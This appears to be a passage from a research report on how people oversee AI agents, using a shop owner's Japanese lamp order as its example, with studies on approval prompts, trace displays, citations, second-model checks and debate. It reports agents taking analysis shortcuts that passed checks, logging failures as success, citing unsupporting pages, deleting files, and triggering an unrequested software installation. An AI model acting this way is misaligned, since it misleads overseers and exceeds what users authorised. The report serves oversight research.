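| According to rules the user had set | 10.9 | 67% |

The model in the second row forwarded all seven overreaching actions to its users. They faced the same decisions as the first group, with eight fewer other requests to distract them, but did no better. Users who set their own rules mostly chose "ask me", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Their results are less comparable because their rules determined which requests reached them and because Yan recruited some of them separately.

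Eighteen actions may be too few to cause fatigue, so the study doesn't rule out that fewer prompts would help over a working day. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Without that item, the group approved about 32% of the overreaching requests. Yan's users also had plain descriptions of what the agent would do, which the lamp owner doesn't have for the contract or the firmware.

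Experts who see only a result can be in the same position. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first counted the task as a success.

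They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. They had missed it because a correct analysis would have produced nearly the same numbers, not because they lacked expertise or attention. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it. They call oversight "nominal" when it offers a pause button or an approval prompt without meeting these conditions. Their account rests on fieldwork in one laboratory, so it shows how such failures arise but not how common they are.

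### How inability leads to fatigue

Both causes appear in real cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that misused their file access by deleting files, overwriting them or leaking secrets. The way users reviewed requests contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, often because the user had switched to "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. A few involved both.

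Prompts in the second group showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine even to a programmer, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Similarly, the lamp owner who approves "the terms" accepts whatever is in the contract.

The larger number for automatic approval doesn't mean that fatigue is the more serious problem for users in general. Most of the reports concern coding agents, whose users can often read what they approve. Harm that nobody notices is also rarely reported. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the damage immediately, as one would expect with missing files. An unfavourable contract term could go unnoticed for years.

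The two causes also reinforce each other. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts together drive users to allow everything. This is a reasonable response to requests that users can't judge. If reading "terms are standard" never helps the owner tell a good order from a bad one, the owner has little reason to keep reading it, and will probably also skim the one message that contains a warning. Showing fewer prompts would not restore the habit of reading unless the remaining ones helped users judge the request.

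Over a longer period, people who delegate to agents may become unable to check the work, rather than just too tired to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing automated systems wears down the skills that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, which is that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. A shop owner who used to read supply contracts, and now only approves an agent's reports on them, may lose the ability to spot a bad clause. The argument is plausible, but most of its evidence comes from other uses of AI and automation, and nobody has yet tested it on people who approve agents' requests over several years.

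### Reasons to keep asking

If approvals catch so few errors, developers could replace them with automated checks. The case for keeping them is that they also make somebody responsible, create a pause and leave the user in charge of the goal.

Responsibility is the weakest of these reasons when the user cannot judge the request. A record of who approved an order is useful to the maker, the shop's accountant and perhaps a court, but it can also place blame on the wrong person. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed for failures they could not have prevented. The lamp owner risks this because approving the order makes the contract harder to escape without making its terms any clearer. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. A sole trader has nobody else to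 assign it to, so more of the burden should fall on the agent's developer.

The pause is worth more, provided the user uses it to find out more. Before approving, the owner can ask the maker about returns or send the page to someone who reads Japanese. Afterwards it may be too late. Among the file incidents where Zhong and colleagues could establish the outcome, 40% caused at least some permanent loss. Passi and Singh favour deliberately adding friction to an agent's work at points where a small error could still be stopped from growing. A pause before signing a three-year contract fits that description better than one before every page the agent opens.

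The strongest reason to ask for users' approval is their authority over goals. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out that users rarely state everything they want, and that no model can recover a preference the user has never expressed. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success on tasks by up to 74%. In April 2026 they also examined 21 agent systems in real use, some of them open-source, and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. That is weaker support, since developers may keep a familiar feature for lack of a better one, and Anthropic has since made automated review its default.

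The mistakes of Anthropic's check nevertheless support their argument. The check let through 17% of the actions in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user could have settled that. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

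Likewise, only the shop owner can decide whether to buy 200 lamps that can't be returned. The owner doesn't need to know Japanese to make that decision, but an agent that reports only "terms are standard, ready to order" hasn't asked them to make it.

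## What an agent should show about what it relied on

Before the agent can ask the owner whether the shop wants 200 lamps it can't return, the agent has to report the returns rule and give the owner some way to check it. Agents already show their users a lot, from lists of links to complete logs, but nearly all the research on these displays has tested people who could read their contents. The owner can't read Japanese, so a display is useful to them only if it makes verification easier.

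### Seven things an agent can show

An agent's trace is the record of its steps, including what it opened, did and noted. Provenance is the record of which source and passage a statement came from. An agent can show all or part of either, along with what it assumed and what it failed to find.

| What the agent shows | In the lamp order | Value to an owner who reads no Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Every page load, click and note | Very little, because it is long and the part that matters is in Japanese |
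| Summary of steps | "Checked the maker's terms, prepared the order" | None, because it could be the same after a misreading |
| Link | The address of the returns page | Opens a page the owner can't read |
| Quoted passage with provenance | The Japanese sentence, its page and the date | Something to send to a person who reads Japanese |
| Page as the agent saw it | A saved copy with the sentence marked | Keeps the evidence if the maker changes the page |
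| Assumptions | "You may want to stop after the first 200 lamps" | The owner can correct a mistake about the shop without any reading |
| What the agent did not find | "No warranty on the page or in the contract" | A question to put to the maker |

The owner can also paste the quoted Japanese sentence into the browser's search box to check, in a few seconds, whether it is on the maker's page. A match rules out an invented quotation, but it doesn't show what the sentence means.

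The summary and the trace, in the table's top two rows, also come from different sources. The model writes the summary, so it can leave out a failed step. The trace comes from the harness, the program around the model that runs its tools and stores the record. That makes the trace less likely to be wrong, but harnesses have faults too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions and the ways they fail. In one failure, the harness stores an error as "completed", so the history looks healthy. Joshi's own harness failed 14 of the 30 items on the checklist, and it showed a reply as complete when the connection had closed early. This is one developer's assessment of one product, but it is a reason not to treat a log entry as proof that a step finished.

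### What people miss when they review an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its plan, a text log of its actions and screenshots.

In the opening study, participants gave the agent three set tasks and reviewed its work as they wished. Together, the participant and the agent failed in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online basket, five of ten to list a site's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve to compare an aquarium's annual passes with day tickets for a family. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which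 affects the price, and two participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items added to the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a citation display explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged whether finished answers were right.

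| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was tested with a different set of three tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks rather than the displays. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows what the agent set out to do but not how well it did it. In the lamp order, it is sensible to open the terms, find the returns rule and prepare the order, but the agent could follow those steps and still take the rule to mean its opposite.

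In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the full log, so that clicking an item took the participant to the highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
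|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, participants who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful signal to check again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. Participants missed only 11 errors with each display, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

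The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if it had not been. A display built from the agent's account will repeat the agent's mistakes and present them more neatly.

Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made accuracy more similar between the displays. The shop owner cannot redo a search in Japanese, so they would probably catch fewer errors with either display than these participants did.

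### Showing only the pages that mattered

Much of a trace doesn't help a person check the agent's answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled all 1,177 steps that agents took in 96 web tasks. Only 297 steps, about 25%, contained evidence that a person would need to trace or verify the answer. The others were mostly page loading, abandoned searches and failed clicks.

The tool HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that contain evidence. It reopens them as live pages in the state the agent left them, with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the relevant parts. An ordinary link often loses that state. For example, if an agent sorted a list of flats by price, the link may open the list unsorted.

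The agents had visited 211 pages that contained evidence. HANSEL displayed 227 pages, 182 of which contained evidence. Its precision, the share of displayed pages that contained evidence, was 80.2%, and its recall, the share of evidence pages that it displayed, was 86.3%. The 29 missing pages are a bigger problem than the irrelevant ones, which waste only a little time, because the user cannot tell from the display that pages are missing. About 16% of the highlights were also invalid, in some cases because the model had treated its own reasoning as text from the page.

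Zhang and colleagues count a page as evidence if the agent relied on it, so even a tool with perfect recall could not show the owner a page the agent never opened, such as the maker's returns page. The tool can, however, show when an answer has no evidence at all. In one task, the agent used what it called "domain knowledge" to name the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum, and an empty display would have made the lack of evidence obvious.

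Fourteen people then each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong, and submitted what they thought was the right answer for each. They alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary chat display with links, and had the full trace in both.

| | Chat display with links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the final answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Final answer right, overall | 75% | 82% |
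| Final answer right, when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Participants saved time, reported less effort and were more confident, all by statistically significant margins, but the gain in accuracy was not significant. This resembles the Microsoft result, although a study of 14 people could easily miss a real improvement of seven points.

Some of the errors could be spotted with very little reading. In one task the agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, which anyone who saw the search box could tell. The lamp owner might catch a similar error on a Japanese order form, because digits and product photographs need no translation. They could see 2,000 in the quantity field, but they could not tell that the agent had confused 未満 ("less than") with 以上 ("at least").

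All 14 participants were proficient in English. One, whose first language was Chinese, remarked that the highlights reduced the amount of English to read or translate. This is only weak evidence that highlighting passages helps people with a limited grasp of the language, and it may not apply to the owner, who knows no Japanese.

### Whether cited pages support the claims

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents, and in 224 of them people could not tell where information came from, what a system had generated, or whether a person had checked it. ChatGPT, for instance, attributed invented articles to the Guardian and to real journalists. Only one of the other 11 kinds of failure, agents going beyond what the user had asked for, was more common. In 184 of the 224 cases, the person was involved at every step, so close involvement did not prevent the problem.

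A genuine page can mislead too. Amazon created listings for independent shops by copying information from their websites, sometimes with AI-generated pictures or the wrong prices. The listings looked ordinary, with no sign that Amazon had written them without showing them to the shops. An agent could quote such a page word for word and still misreport the lamp maker's terms. Provenance should therefore include who published the page as well as its address.

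Invented links now seem to be a smaller problem than citations that don't support the claims they follow. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analyses conversations donated by users of four chatbots, along with controlled tests, and finds that 1% to 2% of the cited links were fabricated. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the search returned, and those claims scored lowest for accuracy. The study covers mainly English conversations.

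*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 48% of the pages supported the claim.

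When Onweller and colleagues let agents search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. A long list of sources therefore doesn't show that a report is well supported.

These support rates may be too low, because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which the page supported the claim 78% to 94% of the time, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Newer models may also do better. But the order of the three measures matters more to the shop owner than the exact rates. Without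 any Japanese, they can see that a link opens and, from the pictures, that the page is about lamps. Both of those measures stay high even when support is poor, so they give the owner little evidence that the page supports the claim.

### Choosing which decisions to report

A short report leaves out nearly everything the agent did, so somebody has to choose what goes in. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models can make that choice. Their software engineering benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. For one part, the researchers removed rules from a program's documentation, and the model had to find behaviour that the documentation no longer specified. For another, they changed a program's behaviour in ways its existing tests failed to catch.

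The remaining part comes closest to the lamp order. It uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had decided. The model gets the session only up to the objection and has to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation and point to the evidence. AI judges scored how well each answer matched the user's actual objection, from 0 to 1. Given the raw session, eight models averaged between 0.26 and 0.51. The researchers' method, which sorts the evidence by the request it belongs to, raised the scores of seven models, but the best still reached only 0.52.

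Every one of those sessions contained something to report. A further test mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that needed no report:

| Model and input | Flagged when needed | Flagged when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw session | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, sorted evidence | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3, raw session | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3, sorted evidence | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, raw session | 46% | 36% |
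| GLM-5.3, sorted evidence | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna would interrupt its user about almost everything. GLM-5.3 with sorted evidence would be more selective, but it would stay silent in nearly half of the cases where the user later objected.

Sun and colleagues also built the method into a review tool for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five cases adapted from real problems. Codex raised the central issue in all five cases when it had the tool and in none when it didn't. In one case, a test appeared to confirm a connection to an online service but had only reused a saved response. They ran each case only once with the tool and once without, so the results show little more than what is possible.

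Choosing which terms to report may be harder in the lamp order than in software, because whether a term matters depends on facts about the shop that the agent may not have. Requiring every purchase report to cover returns, duration, how to end the contract and later costs would reduce the reliance on the agent's judgement. Models find unfavourable contract terms more reliably when the prompt lists the types to look for.

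Fixed headings also make some omissions visible. Suppose a converter removes the returns rule before the model receives the page. A free-form report would not mention returns, and the owner would see nothing odd. If the report must have a heading for returns, the agent has to write "Returns: no rule found". The owner may find it strange that a supplier has no returns rule and ask the maker.

### What still helps someone who cannot read the source

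The most valuable thing the agent can give the owner is probably a passage to show someone else. A Japanese-speaking colleague can then read one sentence instead of searching the maker's site for the relevant rule. The agent should supply the passage in the original characters, because the colleague can't check a translation without them. It should also attach a copy of the whole page, because an exception may appear two lines further down, and the colleague would miss it if they saw only the agent's selection.

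An agent's warnings are useful if they are specific. "The scan is blurred at the figure 300" identifies a doubt that a person could settle by looking at the page. "This report may contain errors" could appear on every order, so it gives the owner no reason to check this one. An agent cannot give a specific warning about a rule it never received.

An agent can tell whether a doubt is worth resolving by comparing the outcomes under each possible reading. If the rule might cover "300 or fewer" instead of "fewer than 300", an order of 200 falls under it either way, so the owner can ignore the question. If the figure might be 30 instead of 300, whether the shop can return its lamps depends on which is right. The agent can report only the uncertainties that would change the decision, and the owner can see that these are worth asking about without knowing which reading is right.

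Stating consequences in the user's own terms, such as "You will have to keep any lamps you can't sell", lets the owner compare the deal with what the shop needs, though the statement is no easier to verify than a translation of the rule. Showing assumptions about the user helps more, because the user knows whether they are true. If the agent in the aquarium task had put its assumption about whether the user lived in Washington State at the top of its answer, the user could easily have corrected the error, whatever language the aquarium's site was in.

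Firmware contains no sentence to quote. The owner can give a specialist the file, its checksum and any test results, but the specialist would need far longer to check the firmware than a colleague who reads Japanese would need to check one line of it.

### A model report for the lamp order

The report below applies these points. It assumes the contract terms described earlier, and nobody has tested it on users.

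| Line in the report | Reason for the line |
|---|---|
| "Do you want 200 lamps if you cannot return any of them?" | Only the owner can answer this, and it needs no Japanese. |
| "Returns: 300個未満のご注文は返品できません. Translation: orders of fewer than 300 cannot be returned. From the maker's own site, opened today. Copy of the page attached." | The owner can search for the characters or send them to someone. The line identifies the publisher as well as the page. |
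| "Unclear: whether this covers faulty lamps. If it does, you pay for any that arrive broken. The maker could confirm by email." | The two readings have different costs, and the owner learns how to settle the question. |
| "Contract: you must buy 200 lamps by 31 March 2028, then at least 600 more by 31 March 2031, unless a signed letter reaches the maker's registered office by 1 January 2028. An unpaid invoice could block the letter. (Definitions; clauses 9.4, 11 and 14.2.)" | It gives quantities and dates instead of "renews automatically". The contract is in English, so the owner can look up the clauses. |
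| "Assumed: you may want to stop after the first 200 lamps." | The owner can correct this at once. |
| "Looked for a warranty on the page and in all 40 pages of the contract: none found. Not opened: the maker's delivery terms, which need a login." | A term that is absent differs from a term the agent could not look for. |
| "Firmware: valid signature from the maker. What the file does is unknown." | A signature shows where the file came from. The second sentence prevents the owner from reading it as a safety check. |
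| "Checked by anyone else: no." | The owner knows that the translation and the dates rest on one agent's reading. |
| "Choose: order and accept the contract / ask the maker first / decline. Firmware needs a separate approval." | Permission to buy lamps does not cover installing software. |

The table omits the price and the payee because the payment provider's confirmation should show them. It also omits the number of pages the agent visited and any description of its process, because these would make the report look thorough without helping the owner check it. The trace should remain available separately for a translator, lawyer or technician who might need it.

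The harness should write the part of an approval request that describes the action. If the model wrote the whole message, it could describe an order but trigger an installation, as it did in the original lamp order. Joshi's checklist also requires an approval request to show the harness's reason for asking first.

This report would still fail in some cases. If the agent misread 未満 ("less than") as "or more", the second line would show the correct Japanese beside the wrong English, and the owner would see nothing wrong. To catch the error, they would have to send the sentence to a colleague who reads Japanese. With the report, the colleague could check it in a minute instead of searching the whole site.

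### Overload and false reassurance

The length of the report should depend on the decision, because users may not read nine lines for every purchase. They become habituated to reports as well as prompts, and participants in the Microsoft studies complained of too much text even in the improved display. A three-year contract with a new supplier justifies all nine lines. A repeat order on unchanged terms may need only one, perhaps "Same terms as your March order, and still no returns". Software can confirm that the terms are unchanged by comparing the new contract with the old one, without relying on the model's memory.

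More information can improve decisions. In the permission experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took longer over the fuller prompts but approved far fewer harmful requests. But they could read everything they saw. For the shop owner, the extra time would be worthwhile only on lines they can judge or pass to someone who can.

False reassurance is harder to answer. People became more confident with HANSEL and with the Microsoft display without clearly becoming more accurate, much like the readers of website terms who used TermSight. A line of Japanese may be especially persuasive because it looks like proof and the owner cannot dispute it. The line "Checked by anyone else: no" and the absence of ticks are meant to counter this. It is not known whether such warnings work, and people may learn to skip them too.

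Developers could find out by planting errors in reports like this one and giving them to people who cannot read the source. The important measures are what share of the errors people catch, including by sending a passage to someone else, and how often they raise false alarms. Helpfulness ratings would be a poor substitute. HANSEL's users rated it well above the ordinary display for spotting problems, but their accuracy had not measurably improved. If owners approve the altered reports as often as the correct ones, the extra lines have taken up their time and made them more confident about orders they still cannot judge.

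## Checking by a second reader

A shop owner who cannot read the lamp maker's page can have someone else read it. A second reader is a person or model other than the agent that examines the source itself. For the lamp order, it might be a colleague who knows Japanese, a lawyer or another AI model. Even an excellent second reader adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the agent.

### When two readers miss the same thing

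Two readers are independent if learning that one of them missed an error doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. Suppose each misses 10% of the terms that matter. If they are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, which is 1%. But a blurred clause is hard for everyone, so misses tend to coincide. The correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both readers miss exactly the same terms. If each reader misses a share *p*, the share that both miss is

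p² + rp(1 − p).

If each reader misses a share p of the errors and their misses have correlation r, both readers miss p² + rp(1 − p) of the errors. Independent readers would both miss p² by chance, and the correlation adds the rest. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, the total is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%.

The owner mainly needs to know how often the second reader catches a term that the agent has missed. That share is (1 − p)(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5 it is only 45%, although the same reader catches 90% of terms overall. The last column of the table combines this share with an assumed false alarm rate of 10% and the earlier lamp figures, in which 5% of orders are wrong, a wrong order loses £2,000 and a sound one earns £200.

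| Correlation | Terms both readers miss | Agent's misses that the second reader catches | Value of the check per order, before paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | £71 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% | £48.50 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | £26 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% | £3.50 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | −£19 |

Readers can share errors because they work from the same input, such as a converted page that has lost the returns rule, or the display that misled all of Bybit's signers. A second reader who sees the agent's report first may also adopt its mistakes. The owner can prevent both problems by giving the second reader the original page and holding back the report. Models can also share errors because they learn from similar data, and the owner can do much less about that.

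### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice exam questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

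Models' errors seem to overlap more on some legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Following the majority of several models can therefore be less accurate than asking one good model.

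A better reason to consult several models is that their disagreement can show the owner when to ask a person. In the same test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, including about nine out of ten that the majority got wrong. The owner can't tell which model is right, and with 15 models, at least one will often disagree with a correct majority too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is a poor stand-in for reading, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, whereas a careful reader can find a returns rule on the page.

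None of these studies had two models read the same contract, so we don't know which row of the table applies to the lamp order. Evidence from software is somewhat more encouraging, since Claude Opus 4.6 reliably found a hidden backdoor that GPT-5.3 Codex never found. But the owner should not assume that two models from different companies are independent.

### A second model that has not seen the report

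A check by a second model could work as follows:

1. The second model, preferably from another company, opens the maker's page and the contract itself. It works from images of the pages if the agent worked from extracted text.
2. It receives the owner's purpose, which is to buy 200 lamps and perhaps stop there, but not the agent's report.
3. It answers a fixed list of questions about returns, duration, ending the contract and later costs, and quotes a passage for each answer.
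4. Software or another model lists the differences between its answers and the agent's report.
5. The owner sends each difference that could change the decision to a person who can settle it, or to the maker.

Holding back the report matters because checking an answer is different from producing one. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it could not recognise right answers to questions it had got wrong. Asking the agent to review its own work is an even weaker check. Ding and colleagues point out that self-critique doesn't guarantee an independent check, and cite a chemistry system in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones.

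Comparing separately written answers also helps catch omissions. Models that judge a summary's faithfulness read the source, but they check only what the summary contains. If the second model writes "orders under 300: no returns" and the agent's report does not mention returns, the comparison reveals the omission. Anthropic's automated check, as first described, could not do this because it did not receive the source.

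The fee for the second model is probably the smallest drawback, since the model only repeats reading that the agent has already done. The owner also has to send a private contract to another company and spend time on the differences. False alarms need not lose much money if the owner asks the maker a question instead of refusing the purchase. The table includes a loss of £19 per order from sound purchases that the owner turns down, but an email to the maker usually causes only a day's delay. At a correlation of 0.5, the check would then be worth nearly £45 per order instead of £26.

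### Two models arguing before a judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed another method, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The method depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. In early tests, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first clear success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They chose hard questions about science fiction stories and gave the judge two possible answers to each. The debaters could read the story, which averaged about 28,000 characters, but the judge could not. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted to show the judge that they came from the story. The judge could ask questions and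 decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the advisers and debaters were students from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
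| Two people | 154 | 84% |
| One person | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 on both sides | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 alone | 76 | 80% |

Debate helped judges when people argued but made no clear difference when GPT-4 did, because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and often repeated quotations. Judges with a single human adviser did worse than those who watched a human debate, even though they saw more of the story (5.8% compared with 3.5%). So certifying quotations stopped people from inventing passages, but they could still choose which ones to show. In 52% of the wrong verdicts reached with a single human adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them. An opponent could have quoted that evidence, though debaters defending the right answer also overlooked important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

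Later experiments mostly used models. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and that more persuasive debaters improved the results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed when the judge could see everything.

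*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticizes this pattern, arguing that hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for a real gap in ability, which is what worries researchers about very capable AI. But the shop owner really cannot read the text, so experiments that hide it are the most relevant ones here, even if they are a poor model for overseeing advanced AI.

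Carro and colleagues tested a gap in knowledge instead. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert judges. The share of human judges who chose the correct statement from a pair rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single adviser produced no improvement. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When models judged, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Replacing the human judge with a model may therefore lose the benefit.

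In the lamp order, one model could argue for signing and another against it. The opponent would have a reason to look for the returns rule and the renewal clause, which the original report omitted. This goes beyond the experiments, where researchers supplied a question and two answers. Unlike Michael and colleagues' judges, the owner couldn't read the certified quotations, because the page is in Japanese. The two models might also share a mistake, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that framing affects how people interpret truthful evidence, so even true quotations can mislead.

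### What untrained interpreters miss

A Japanese-speaking colleague is the obvious human second reader, but people who know two languages can't always translate accurately between them. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where relatives or bilingual staff often interpret for patients. The review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* describes a 2012 study by Flores and colleagues of 57 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts.

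| Who interpreted | Visits | Share of errors that could affect care |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 20 | 12% |
| Untrained interpreter | 27 | 22% |
| Nobody | 10 | 20% |

Among professionals with more than 100 hours of training, the share was only 2%. Training seems to matter more than job title, although the sample was small. These percentages measure how serious the errors were, not how many there were. Even among professionals, omissions made up about 42% of errors.

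In an earlier study by the same group, interpreters' errors included leaving out questions about drug allergies and telling one mother to put an antibiotic in her child's ears, according to *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, raters judged about half of the errors by untrained interpreters to be important. Studies define an important error differently, which may explain part of the gap between 22% and 50%.

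The bicycle shop's colleague has an easier job than an interpreter, who must remember speech and translate it immediately. The colleague can reread one written sentence and look up 未満 ("fewer than"). The colleague's mistakes are also less likely than another model's to match the agent's. But the hospital results are a good reason to hire a professional for the contract's technical terms.

### The American rule on critical translations

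American law already requires a human second reader in one setting. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes, and its regulations cover hospitals, clinics and insurers that serve people with limited English. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three circumstances:

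- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The rule also restricts the use of untrained interpreters. For example, providers may rely on a child to interpret only temporarily in an emergency.

Two recent changes left the translation requirement in place. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity, but the US health department (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin, which include language access. In July 2026, HHS narrowed its rules under Title VI, a separate civil rights law, to cover only intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, notes that this change applies only to Title VI.

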